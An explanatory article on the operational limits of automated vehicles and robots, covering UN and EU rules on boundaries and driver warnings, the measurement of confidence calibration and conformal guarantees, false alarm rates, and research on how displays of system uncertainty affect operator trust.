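Carmakers write down one boundary for the whole vehicle, called the operational design domain (ODD), rather than expecting drivers to combine the limits of each part. The UN defines it as the conditions "under which an Automated Driving System feature is designed to operate", as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. An ODD states what the designers intended, whereas a competency boundary depends on how the car performs. If a car often misses stopped lorries at dusk, dusk is outside its competency boundary even if the ODD includes it.

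European Commission guidelines require manufacturers to declare at least the road types, geographical area, weather and light, speed range and any other conditions for safe operation. A draft UN rule for automated driving has a similar list that also includes other road users and the traffic around the car, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

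While driving, the car has to compare each item on the list with what it can measure:

| Condition | How the car can check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Speed below 110 km/h | Wheel sensors | Very little |
| Motorways only | Satellite position and a map | The map may be old, or the car may be on a parallel road |
| No heavy rain | Rain sensor and camera contrast | Somebody has to define "heavy" as a number |
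| No ice | Air temperature and wheel slip | Gentle driving reveals little about grip |

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), shows how much of this a regulator can demand. Many countries outside Europe also use UNECE's vehicle rules. The regulation covers driver assistance systems, which steer the car and control its speed while the driver supervises. The system must "aim to" detect its boundaries, a phrase the regulation uses for requirements that may not always be achievable. The manufacturer must tell the approval authority which boundaries the system can detect and how, and justify why failing to detect any others doesn't affect safe operation.

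The regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent rapid switching at the boundary. If a system turned off whenever visibility fell below 150 metres and turned on again as soon as it rose above 150, patchy fog could switch it on and off every few seconds. Turning it on again only at 200 metres would avoid most of this.

### What the list misses

A list of separate limits doesn't account for how conditions combine. Suppose an ODD allows speeds up to 110 kilometres per hour and visibility down to 60 metres. A car that needs about 110 metres to stop from that speed could be inside both limits and still be unable to stop within the distance it can see. Even on a dry road, 60 metres is enough only up to about 70 kilometres per hour. The designer could require 110 metres of visibility at all speeds, but that would rule out safe slow driving in fog. A rule that lowers the maximum speed as visibility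 falls is better, but harder to explain in a manual.

In April 2026, WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, proposed changes to the UN's guidance that concern two of these gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), one change would clarify that dependencies exist between the conditions' values as well as between the conditions themselves. According to a related entry, another is needed because the ODD does not define traffic behaviour. Two cities could therefore fit the same ODD even if drivers in one routinely ignore lane markings.

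A fixed list of permitted conditions does not account for changes in the car. Worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance, and a scratched lens shortens the distance at which the camera detects a pedestrian. The list also cannot include every strange object on the road, such as the astronaut in Pohland and Tomlin's simulation.

### Inform, hand over or stop

A system that detects a boundary can tell the user, ask the user to take control, or slow down and stop by itself. The choice depends on the warning time, on whether anyone is ready to act, and on whether there is a safe place to stop:

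| Response | When it works well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inform the user | Before departure, or well ahead of the boundary | The user misses or misunderstands the message |
| Hand over control | The person is alert and has the controls and enough time | The person takes over too late or without knowing what is happening |
| Slow and stop | Nobody is ready, and a safe place is close | The stopped vehicle becomes an obstacle |

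Warning time differs greatly between boundaries. The end of an approved stretch of motorway is on the map, so a car can announce it kilometres ahead. A car travelling at 110 kilometres per hour reaches a fog bank 200 metres away in about six and a half seconds. A camera that fails suddenly gives no warning. If a distracted person needs ten seconds to put down a phone and take in the traffic, a handover is reasonable for the end of the motorway but not for the other two.

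Some rules are meant to shorten that time. In automated lane keeping, the car drives itself in its lane and the driver can do other things. UNECE explains that the UN's rule for these systems requires on-board entertainment displays to switch off as soon as the car asks the driver to take over. Under the new UN rules for automated driving, the system must also check that the person is ready before it hands over control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT.

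In driver assistance, the person should be watching the road already. Regulation 171 sets the slowest permitted response if the driver looks away at more than 10 kilometres per hour:

- After 5 seconds, the car tells the driver to look at the road.
- After 8 seconds, it strengthens the warning with sound or vibration.
- After 13 seconds, it tells the driver to take control immediately.
- After 18 seconds, it begins to bring itself to a safe stop.

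At 110 kilometres per hour, a car travels 550 metres in 18 seconds. The sequence protects a driver who has fallen ill on a clear road, but it is much too slow for a fog bank.

Automated driving systems need to be able to stop without help, whether or not they rely on a person as a fallback. SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed making this explicit in the UN's guidance. Under its wording, both kinds of system would have to aim to stop in a safe location after leaving the ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that if the fallback user doesn't take over, the car must carry out a manoeuvre to minimise the risk and be able to change lanes during it. The ability to change lanes matters on a motorway because the hard shoulder is usually a much safer place to stop than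 the middle lane.

### Why tell the user at all?

A system that can detect that it is near its limit could act on this without telling the user. A computer can start braking within a fraction of a second, and it can monitor continuously without getting bored. This approach is largely right for a passenger with no steering wheel. A message that fog has reduced the car's competence would only worry the passenger, who needs to know little more than why the car has stopped and what happens next.

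It is less convincing for people who have choices that the machine lacks. A dispatcher can send another robot, phone the recipient or wait until the rain stops. A driver who learns before leaving that the car will probably have to stop in the mountains can take the train. An automatic stop would keep both journeys safe, but the parcel would be late and the driver stranded.

Acting on every detected limit can also make a machine useless. Pohland and Tomlin's vehicle seldom reached its goal when it backed away whenever the whole image scored low. A person who could see that the astronaut was off to one side could have sent the vehicle past.

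The system fails to detect some limits. A driver who knows that the cameras work poorly in low sun can slow down even if no alarm sounds. But this is a weak safeguard, because people supervise less as a system improves. Regulation 171 acknowledges that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it to always work correctly.

It makes sense for the machine to act when there is little time, and to tell people about limits that affect decisions they have the time and means to make. That message can name the affected part. Marusich, Files and colleagues call for multidimensional confidence measures in large systems made of other systems, in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*. Whether users can follow several indicators at once is a separate question.

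### What the law requires

Regulation 171 sets the most detailed duties to inform users. Its original text came into force on 22 September 2024. While the car is moving, the system must tell the driver when it detects that it has reached a boundary, when it detects one ahead, and when a failure affects it. The manufacturer must also provide free information in plain language about the system's capabilities, limitations and boundaries, and about what the car does when it reaches or exceeds a boundary. Its documents and videos for customers must not mislead them about what the system can do.

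These duties leave manufacturers a lot of freedom. The regulation doesn't require them to give drivers detection distances for fog or darkness, the kind of figures NHTSA has requested from Tesla. It also doesn't specifically require that drivers learn which boundaries the system can't detect, even though drivers most need to watch for those themselves.

Vague wording is another problem. The National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) criticises the statement that a system keeps the car at a "safe distance", because people disagree about what is safe. It also criticises "detects objects", because readers have to guess whether size, colour or shape matters.

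The rules for automated driving are at different stages:

| Rule | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | In force since 22 January 2021; a revised version since 4 January 2023 |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving, for countries in a 1998 agreement that includes the US | Approved in June 2026; each country decides how to adopt it |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving, for countries in a 1958 agreement | Could take effect at the end of January 2027 |

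The dates for Regulation 157 come from the United Nations (2020) treaty record and UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the approval in June. Regulation 185 is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

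A global technical regulation has no direct legal force. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it. Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the text into its own regulations. The draft Sidley describes requires the system to tell users immediately whether an attempt to activate a feature has succeeded, but sets no numerical performance standards.

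The EU AI Act of 2024 has broader disclosure duties for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 13 requires the supplier to give instructions to the organisations that use the system. These must cover its accuracy, limitations and foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or unsafe. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits and guard against relying on it too much. These duties are owed to the organisation and its staff, so a job applicant would not receive the instructions.

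Neither article applies directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules, but the Act requires the European Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes certain later vehicle rules. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for uses on the Act's own list and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so suppliers should check the current consolidated text.

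### Does disclosure shift the blame?

Critics can fairly object that a published limit protects the manufacturer more than the driver. If a car crashes in fog, the manufacturer can point to a warning deep in the manual. Regulation 171 states that the driver remains responsible, and that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand the information.

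The objection gets stronger as assistance takes over more of the driving, because drivers would do less while remaining responsible for everything. An amendment to Regulation 171 lets the car start manoeuvres itself and skip some requests for hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed wider rules that would allow overtaking without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) calls the technology risky. Norway's representative also had reservations, according to GlobalAutoRegs, because the changes could bring assistance too close to automated driving.

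Keeping the limit secret would not help drivers, because a driver who never learned about it would still be legally responsible for a crash and would have had less chance to avoid it. A written limit can also count against the manufacturer. If a company declares that its system detects fog and warns drivers in time, investigators can compare that claim with the car's records.

Disclosure should add to the manufacturer's duties, not replace them. Regulation 171 partly does this by requiring manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse and to justify every boundary that the system can't detect. After a crash, it would be fair to ask whether the driver could have acted on the information with the time and controls available. A driver can't do so if the warning comes four seconds before impact or the limit appears only in a manual.

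## Testing whether reported confidence is right

A warning can meet every disclosure rule and still be wrong. Suppose the parcel robot reports 90 percent confidence before each delivery but succeeds only 60 percent of the time. A dispatcher who believes the display will overtrust the robot. If the robot does succeed 90 percent of the time but the dispatcher ignores the display, the problem is the dispatcher's trust. These problems have different remedies, so researchers have to test the robot's confidence and the user's trust separately. They can test the confidence without users, from a record of the robot's reports and the outcomes.

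### Calibration

Reported confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system succeeds. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this as

P(success, given confidence *c*) = *c*, for every value of *c*

Here is a record of 200 deliveries (the numbers are invented):

| Stated confidence | Deliveries | Successes | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
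| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The robot looks overconfident in the top row and underconfident in the bottom one. Chance is unlikely to explain the top row, because a robot with a true success rate of 90 percent would succeed 80 or fewer times out of 100 in only about one test in 500. The bottom row is weaker evidence, since 20 or more successes in 40 deliveries would happen about one time in eight with a true rate of 40 percent.

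The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success, weighted by the number of deliveries:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07

The ECE depends on how the tester groups the deliveries, a weakness that Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* With all 200 deliveries in one group, the average confidence is 74 percent, the success rate is 71 percent and the ECE is only 0.03, because the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel out.

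The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

- 90 percent row: 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17
- 70 percent row: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- 40 percent row: 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.26

The average of these, weighted by the number of deliveries, is 0.200. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50 percent would score 0.25.

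### Calibrated but useless

The robot succeeded in 71 percent of the 200 deliveries. An indicator that showed 71 percent every time would have an ECE of 0 on this record, but the dispatcher could not use it to decide which deliveries to hold back. Its Brier score would be 0.71 × 0.29 ≈ 0.206, slightly worse than the miscalibrated indicator's score, because the miscalibrated indicator gives lower confidence to the deliveries that fail more often.

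*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared its own confidence method with always reporting the average success rate, using simulated tests of a robot arm. Always reporting the average gave a better expected calibration error (0.017, compared with 0.062), but it could not distinguish failed runs from successful ones any better than guessing. The paper's method gave a failed run lower confidence than a successful one about 88 percent of the time.

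Seemingly good results should also be compared with a constant prediction. On a real arm, the method had a Brier score of 0.27 for folding a towel. The arm succeeded in 24 of 48 attempts, so a display that always showed 50 percent would have scored a better 0.25. On the other two tasks, a constant equal to the arm's success rate would also have scored slightly better, although nobody knows that rate in advance. Huang and colleagues conclude that the signal remains informative on a real robot, but these scores are weak evidence for that.

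A more direct test is whether the confidence improves decisions. In 300 simulated runs, a more capable controller briefly took over in the 10 percent of runs with the highest estimated risk, and the success rate rose from 88.7 to 94.7 percent. Takeovers in 9 percent of runs chosen at random raised it only to 89.7 percent. The researchers chose the risky runs afterwards from complete recordings, so a robot that had to choose during the task might do worse.

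### Why class probabilities are poor confidence estimates

The moon vehicle's network classified an astronaut as smooth ground with 98 percent confidence because its training images included no astronauts. Class probabilities can also be wrong on familiar kinds of images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old network of 5 layers with a newer one of 110. The old network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

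The likely reason is that training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the right label. Once the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident about them, and this extra confidence may not be justified on new images. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while the probabilities got worse.

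Newer networks can instead be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in three recent image networks on familiar data. Users therefore can't correct the displayed confidence by subtracting a fixed amount.

For robots, the probabilities may also measure the wrong thing. Zollo and Zemel studied networks whose probabilities refer to the next movement, not the whole task. Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. After an irreversible failure, such as knocking over a bottle, a network could still assign a very high probability to its next movement.

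One alternative is to train a second network to predict whether the first is right. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* that the first network's class probabilities overlapped heavily for right and wrong labels, while the second network's scores were mostly near 1 for right labels and near 0 for wrong ones.

### What recalibration can fix

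Recalibration adjusts a network's confidence after training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides every class score *s* by one number, *T*, before converting the scores to probabilities:

*p*<sub>*c*</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>*c*</sub>/*T*</sup> / Σ e<sup>*s*<sub>*k*</sub>/*T*</sup>, summed over all classes *k*

Engineers choose *T* using labelled images held back from training. With a *T* of 2, the moon vehicle's confidence that the astronaut is smooth ground would fall from 98 to 82 percent. The classification would not change, because dividing all the scores by the same number keeps them in the same order.

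Recalibration often can't make an indicator better at separating good cases from bad. In the delivery record, changing 90 percent to 80 percent and 40 percent to 50 percent would improve the Brier score from 0.200 to 0.193, but the dispatcher would still see the same deliveries ranked highest and lowest.

Temperature scaling can greatly reduce ECE on familiar images. It lowered the ECE of one of Hekler and colleagues' networks from 0.094 to 0.016. But the method assumes that new images come from the same source as the ones used to choose *T*. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks that classify images of the Earth, chose *T* on clean images and then tested the networks under heavy cloud. One network's ECE was 0.400 before recalibration and 0.403 after. Recalibration raised the ECE of another of Hekler and colleagues' networks by 0.034 on the most heavily distorted images.

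Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers and tested them under realistic changes, such as a different medical scanner. Averaging several networks, each adapted from a large pretrained one, gave the best calibration. Improving calibration under changed conditions often worsened it under familiar ones, so a designer may have to choose which conditions to favor.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

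Conformal prediction, which some robots use to set alarm thresholds, can also produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the basic method. For a probability of 90 percent and 1,000 examples, it works like this:

1. Take 1,000 labelled images that the network did not train on.
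2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the right label.
3. Sort the scores and use the 901st smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new image, keep every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

As with the alarm thresholds, a new image from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its score is among the lowest 901 of 1,001 at least 90 percent of the time. This holds even if the network is very inaccurate, but the sets may then contain too many labels to be useful.

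The 90 percent guarantee is an average over all deliveries. If nine deliveries in ten are in dry weather, a robot could have the right answer in its set every time it is dry and never when it rains, and still reach 90 percent. Setting a separate cut-off for rain would fix this, given enough rainy examples. Angelopoulos and Bates note that, in general, no method can guarantee 90 percent for every individual input.

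Luo, Zhao and colleagues use conformal prediction to limit how often a warning system misses a dangerous situation (*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, 2021). They need only about 30 examples of danger to set a limit of 5 percent. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the lowest limit that *N* examples can support as 1/(*N* + 1), so its 25 unsafe drone flights could support a limit of about 4 percent.

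A guaranteed miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. When Luo and colleagues limited the miss rate to 5 percent for a simulated gripper, the system missed 5 percent of failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11 percent of good ones. When they replaced the danger score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system gave false alarms on at least 90 percent of good grasps.

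The guarantee can also fail when conditions change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a version that tolerates change up to a limit that someone has to choose. The robot can also cause the change itself. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), updating a robot's safety margins may invalidate the guarantee, because the robot then behaves differently from when engineers collected the data.

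### When failures are rare

Suppose failures occur in 1 of every 1,000 minutes. An indicator catches 95 percent of them and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of good minutes. Over 100,000 minutes:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No failure | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 warnings, about 4.5 percent, are real. The operator gets more than one false alarm an hour and a real warning about every 17 hours. The indicator is still informative, because a warning raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 4.5 percent and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.005 percent. But a display showing "failure likely" at each warning would be wrong about 95 percent of the time.

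Catching every failure would raise the share of real warnings only from 4.5 to 4.8 percent. The designer would have to cut false alarms to about one in 1,000 good minutes for half the warnings to be real. At 4.5 percent, there are 21 needless warnings for each real one, which may be acceptable if the robot only slows down for a minute but probably isn't if each warning calls a dispatcher.

Laboratory tests can hide this problem because they usually include many failures. If failures occurred in half of the test minutes, 98 percent of the same indicator's warnings would be real. Testers should report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, then use them to calculate the share of warnings that would be real at the failure rate expected in use.

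### Who checks the monitor?

A monitor also has a competency boundary, as the satellite receiver's integrity check did in the lobby. A second monitor could check the first, but it would have a boundary too, as would any monitor added after it. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment in novel situations.

Engineers can still make undetected failures rarer, for example by using two independent sensors, so that a failure goes unnoticed only if both are wrong but their readings agree. Testers should check the independence by counting how often both fail together. Extra sensors also add false alarms. Suppose a second, independent monitor catches 80 percent of failures, also gives false alarms in 2 percent of good minutes, and either monitor can raise a warning. The system would then miss 1 failure in 100 instead of 5, but only about 2.4 percent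 of warnings would be real.

Another way is to use a simpler monitor. An engineer can test a rule such as "stop if fewer than half of the lidar pulses return" over its whole range, which is impossible for a neural network that takes in camera images. The rule also has a boundary, but the engineer can find it. However, simple rules cover fewer problems, and this one would not detect the astronaut.

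Testers can also cause faults on purpose by covering a lens, unplugging an antenna or loosening a wheel. Unplugging the *Royal Majesty*'s antenna in port might have shown that no lasting alarm sounded on the bridge. If a monitor detects a covered lens in all of 60 trials, its true miss rate for that fault is very likely below 5 percent. These trials don't show how the monitor would handle a fault that nobody thought to test, or how often it raises false alarms, which takes many hours of normal operation to measure.

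### What a test should record

Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2021), in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, propose four groups of measures for a robot's self-assessment. They caution that some still lack thorough validation. These are the most useful ones for testing confidence:

| Group | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
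| Uncertainty | Confidence and result for each task | Whether higher confidence goes with better results |
| Performance | Success rate on accepted tasks as the robot refuses more of them | Whether it refuses the right tasks |
| Time | Predicted and actual completion times, and the time from warning to failure | Whether forecasts are accurate and leave time to act |
| Events | Interventions, repeated attempts and performance outside acceptable bounds | Trouble that a final "delivered" would hide |

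In the delivery record, refusing the 40 percent group would raise the success rate on accepted tasks from 71 to 76 percent. Refusing the 70 percent group as well would raise it to 80 percent, but the robot would then make only half of the deliveries. With the constant indicator, the robot could only refuse deliveries at random, so the rate would stay at about 71 percent.

Norton and colleagues also describe a score that rewards good decisions to refuse. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 3 and a refusal scores 0. Accepting a delivery is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 75 percent. A robot that followed its stated confidence would accept only the 90 percent group and earn 80 − 3 × 20 = 20 points. If it accepted everything, it would lose 32 points. With the constant indicator, it would refuse every delivery and score 0.

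Testers should also record the weather, place and load for each task, since a robot can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in rain. If a person takes over whenever confidence is low, nobody learns whether the robot would have failed, and the low-confidence rows of the table stay empty. If the robot would have succeeded in some of those runs, counting them all as failures would make it look overconfident or hide underconfidence. The test needs some runs in which the robot continues despite low confidence, in simulation or somewhere a failure would do no harm.

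## Designing the display

A dispatcher watching several delivery robots at once has little time to study any one robot's confidence scores. Even well-tested scores help little if the dispatcher misses them or doesn't know how to respond. The designer has to choose how many scores to show, what they describe, what form they take and when they appear. Researchers have compared some of these options directly, mostly in small simulator and computer experiments.

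### One score or one per part

Separate scores, as on the 2015 panel, can help a dispatcher choose a remedy, but they take more reading than a single score.

Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, compared the two approaches with 20 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself at 70 miles per hour while the drivers watched the road. One display had a single icon for the whole system, and the other had separate icons for steering and speed control. An icon turned from blue to red and shook when the system became uncertain. Each driver used both displays and experienced one failure with each. In one drive, the car did not steer properly into a curve, and in the other it did not brake for a vehicle ahead. No alarm announced the failure, and the drivers had four seconds to avoid a collision.

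The second icon made no significant difference to how soon or how safely drivers took over. Ten drivers preferred two icons, eight preferred one and two were undecided. Those who liked the detail often said it made them more aware of what the system was doing, while others found it unnecessary or too much work to follow. Some worried that they would take over only the function with the red icon, which would be dangerous because any failure switched off the whole system. The takeovers did not support this concern, as drivers used both the steering wheel and the pedals in 14 of 20 takeovers with each display.

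Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) report the same experiment more positively in *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*. They found that the display's effect on takeovers depended on driving experience, that less experienced drivers benefited most, and that the added workload limited the benefit. The thesis does not test whether experience changed the effect, so both accounts could be right if averaging across all drivers hid a gain among the less experienced. Perhaps experienced drivers can already tell from faded lane markings that the steering may fail. But 20 drivers are very few to divide by experience, so the finding is more a reason to run a larger study than a basis for a design.

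The drivers were also told to watch the road, which left the display little to add. Separate scores may help a dispatcher more, because a dispatcher in a control room can't see the road.

Kunze recommends letting users choose how much detail they see. This would suit different tastes, but someone who turned off the detail when the system was working well might need it when something goes wrong. A display could instead show a summary and open the details when one part's score drops.

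More detail also takes longer to read. *Spatial Visualization of Sensor Information for Automated Vehicles* (Yan, Baumann and colleagues, 2019) tested two ways of showing whether a car's front and rear radars were working reliably. One used ticks and crosses. The other added a picture of the car and its surroundings, with each radar's range in green or red. Fifteen people watched videos of a car approaching an obstacle, then chose whether to have the car stop, have it drive around the obstacle, or take control themselves.

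People took over more often with the picture, but they took an average of 4.4 seconds to decide, compared with 3.0 seconds with the symbols and 1.8 with no radar information. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 39 metres in the extra 1.4 seconds between the picture and the symbols. Trust ratings did not differ significantly. Yan and colleagues did not report whether taking over was the right choice, so the picture may have made people better informed or just more cautious. The delay is acceptable for a dispatcher whose robot has stopped safely, but often not for a driver at motorway speed.

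### Does one faulty part lower trust in the others?

Separate scores are most useful if people can trust each component separately. Psychologists call this component-specific trust. In system-wide trust, by contrast, a fault in one component changes how much people trust the others.

In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, Keller and Rice (2009) studied people who monitored aviation gauges with two automated aids. When one aid was unreliable and the other was perfect, people tended to treat the two as a unit, and the unreliable aid lowered their trust in the perfect one.

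*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews the studies that followed. Several found the same effect with drones and transport systems. Feedback on how each part had performed reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another study, four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape produced as much system-wide trust as four that looked alike.

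In contrast, operators in two older experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant lost trust in the faulty subsystem but not in the others. Those experiments ran over several days, while most later ones gave people less than an hour with the system and often put them under time pressure. Lopez and colleagues suggest that either difference could matter. If they are right, a trained dispatcher might be better than a student in a laboratory at judging each part separately, except during an emergency.

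Lopez and colleagues then tried giving each part its own voice. In their experiment, 82 students used a simulated smart home that could adjust the lights in four rooms. For half of the students, one voice assistant controlled all the rooms. For the other half, each room had an assistant with its own name and voice. All four rooms worked perfectly for 12 rounds. For the next 48 rounds, the living room worked only 60 percent of the time. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each stage:

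| | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Average of the other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

Trust in the working rooms did not change significantly with four voices, but it rose with one voice, which is the reverse of what Keller and Rice found. Lopez and colleagues conclude that the four voices encouraged component-specific trust, because a fault in one room no longer affected trust in the others.

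However, the students who heard one voice arguably had the better-calibrated trust. The other three rooms never failed, so their rating of 65 was closer to the truth than the 42 given by students who heard four voices. The gap between the working rooms and the faulty one was 44 points with one voice and 18 with four. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the one-voice group may have been calibrating its trust, but consider this less likely. The number of voices had no significant effect on how often people used the automation.

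In both versions, the assistant named the room whenever it failed to adjust the lights. This may be why both groups could pick out the bad room, so naming the faulty part seems worthwhile. The case for giving each part its own personality is weak.

A fault in one part can also justify distrusting the parts that depend on it. If the parcel robot's position estimate is wrong, its route will be wrong even though the planner is working. Lopez and colleagues make a similar point about a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works. The display should therefore show which parts depend on the faulty one, so that the dispatcher distrusts the route but not the wheels.

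### Level, trend, cause or forecast

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, divide what a display can tell an operator into three levels. They adapted the levels from a theory of situation awareness in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. For the parcel robot at the office door, the levels might look like this:

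| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "At the entrance, heading for room 12" |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | "Stopped: satellite position is unreliable indoors" |
| 3 | Predicted results and their uncertainty | "Unlikely to reach room 12 without help" |

An operator does not always need all three. Chen and colleagues note that in an urgent situation, the proposed action and the predicted result may be enough. An operator deciding whether to let the robot cross a road now, for instance, can read the explanation after the robot is safely across.

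The explanation matters more when the operator has to fix something. Chen and colleagues list the possible outcomes of a decision to use automation. People can correctly accept good advice or reject bad advice, or they can wrongly accept bad advice (misuse) or reject good advice (disuse). In a further kind of error, the operator rightly overrides the machine but then does the wrong thing. A dispatcher might see that confidence is low, take over the steering and then skid on wet marble. A low score would be enough to prevent misuse, but the display would have to show the cause to warn the dispatcher to slow down.

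A trend can show how much time is left before a system reaches its limit. Suppose the robot's protection level, its bound on its own position error, is 20 metres, and the alert limit for finding the right building is 25 metres. If the protection level has been 20 metres all morning, there is no hurry, but if it was 10 metres ten seconds ago and keeps rising at the same rate, it will reach the limit in five seconds. Chen and colleagues cite a proposal to show operators the history of a system's performance as well as its present state, which would reveal such a rise. A trend is less useful for sudden changes, such as a broken cable. Noisy measurements can also make it jump around, so the designer would have to smooth it, which delays the warning.

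A forecast is often the closest of these to the operator's decision, particularly if it covers more than one option. A dispatcher who reads "20 percent chance of reaching room 12 alone, 90 percent with remote steering" can see how much intervening would help. Chen and colleagues recommend letting operators compare several solutions in this way. But the 90 percent figure is harder to produce, because it also depends on the dispatcher's skill and the radio link.

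All of this adds to the operator's workload. Chen and colleagues suggest having the machine calculate the chance of success, so the operator doesn't have to work it out from raw readings. They also don't expect trust to rise whenever a display shows more, since the extra information may reveal that the machine is unreliable.

### Choosing a form

The same level of confidence can appear as a lamp, a bar, a sentence or a buzz in the seat. Each form has practical strengths and weaknesses:

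| Form | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | A quick check of a few states | Hides differences within a state, and a broken lamp may look like good news |
| Bar | Many levels, and comparisons between parts | Can suggest more precision than the score has |
| Words | A cause or a suggested action | Take time to read |
| Icon | Naming a part in little space | People have to learn what it means |
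| Colour | Urgency | Some people can't tell certain colours apart |
| Sound | Reaching someone who is looking elsewhere | Other noise can mask it, and frequent sounds annoy people |
| Vibration | Reaching one person without disturbing others | Works only if the person is touching the device |

The number of levels should depend on what the user can do. If a dispatcher can leave the robot alone, watch it closely or take over, three levels are probably enough. A bar with 100 steps would suggest a precision that a score based on 25 simulated runs doesn't have.

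The best evidence on colour comes from *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018). The study tested 11 ways to show low, medium or high uncertainty on a road scene, including hue, size, transparency, blur and flashing. Forty-six people sorted each marking's three versions by urgency and rated its suitability.

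Hue, which ran from blue through purple to red, did best on both sorting and suitability. The sorting score was 1 if everyone chose the same order and 0.5 if people were evenly split over the direction. Hue scored 0.96 for markings about steering and 0.99 for markings about speed. Its average suitability ratings were 83 and 79 out of 100, while the next best marking, transparency, had 68 and 59. Grain, the coarseness of a pattern, scored only 0.52 on sorting when it marked speed, so people hardly agreed on which end was urgent.

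For four markings, including size and crispness, the order was the reverse of that found in earlier research on maps. Kunze and colleagues think this is because uncertainty on a map means vague data, while in a car it means the driver may soon have to act. A designer who borrowed a convention from maps could therefore mislead drivers.

The participants sorted by "urgency" because people in a pilot study had struggled with "uncertainty". They saw all three versions side by side on a monitor, not while driving. The study therefore shows that blue to red is a natural scale of urgency, but it does not show that drivers would notice the change in time or trust the car more appropriately. About one man in twelve has trouble telling some reds and greens apart, so a colour should always come with a word, shape or position with the same meaning.

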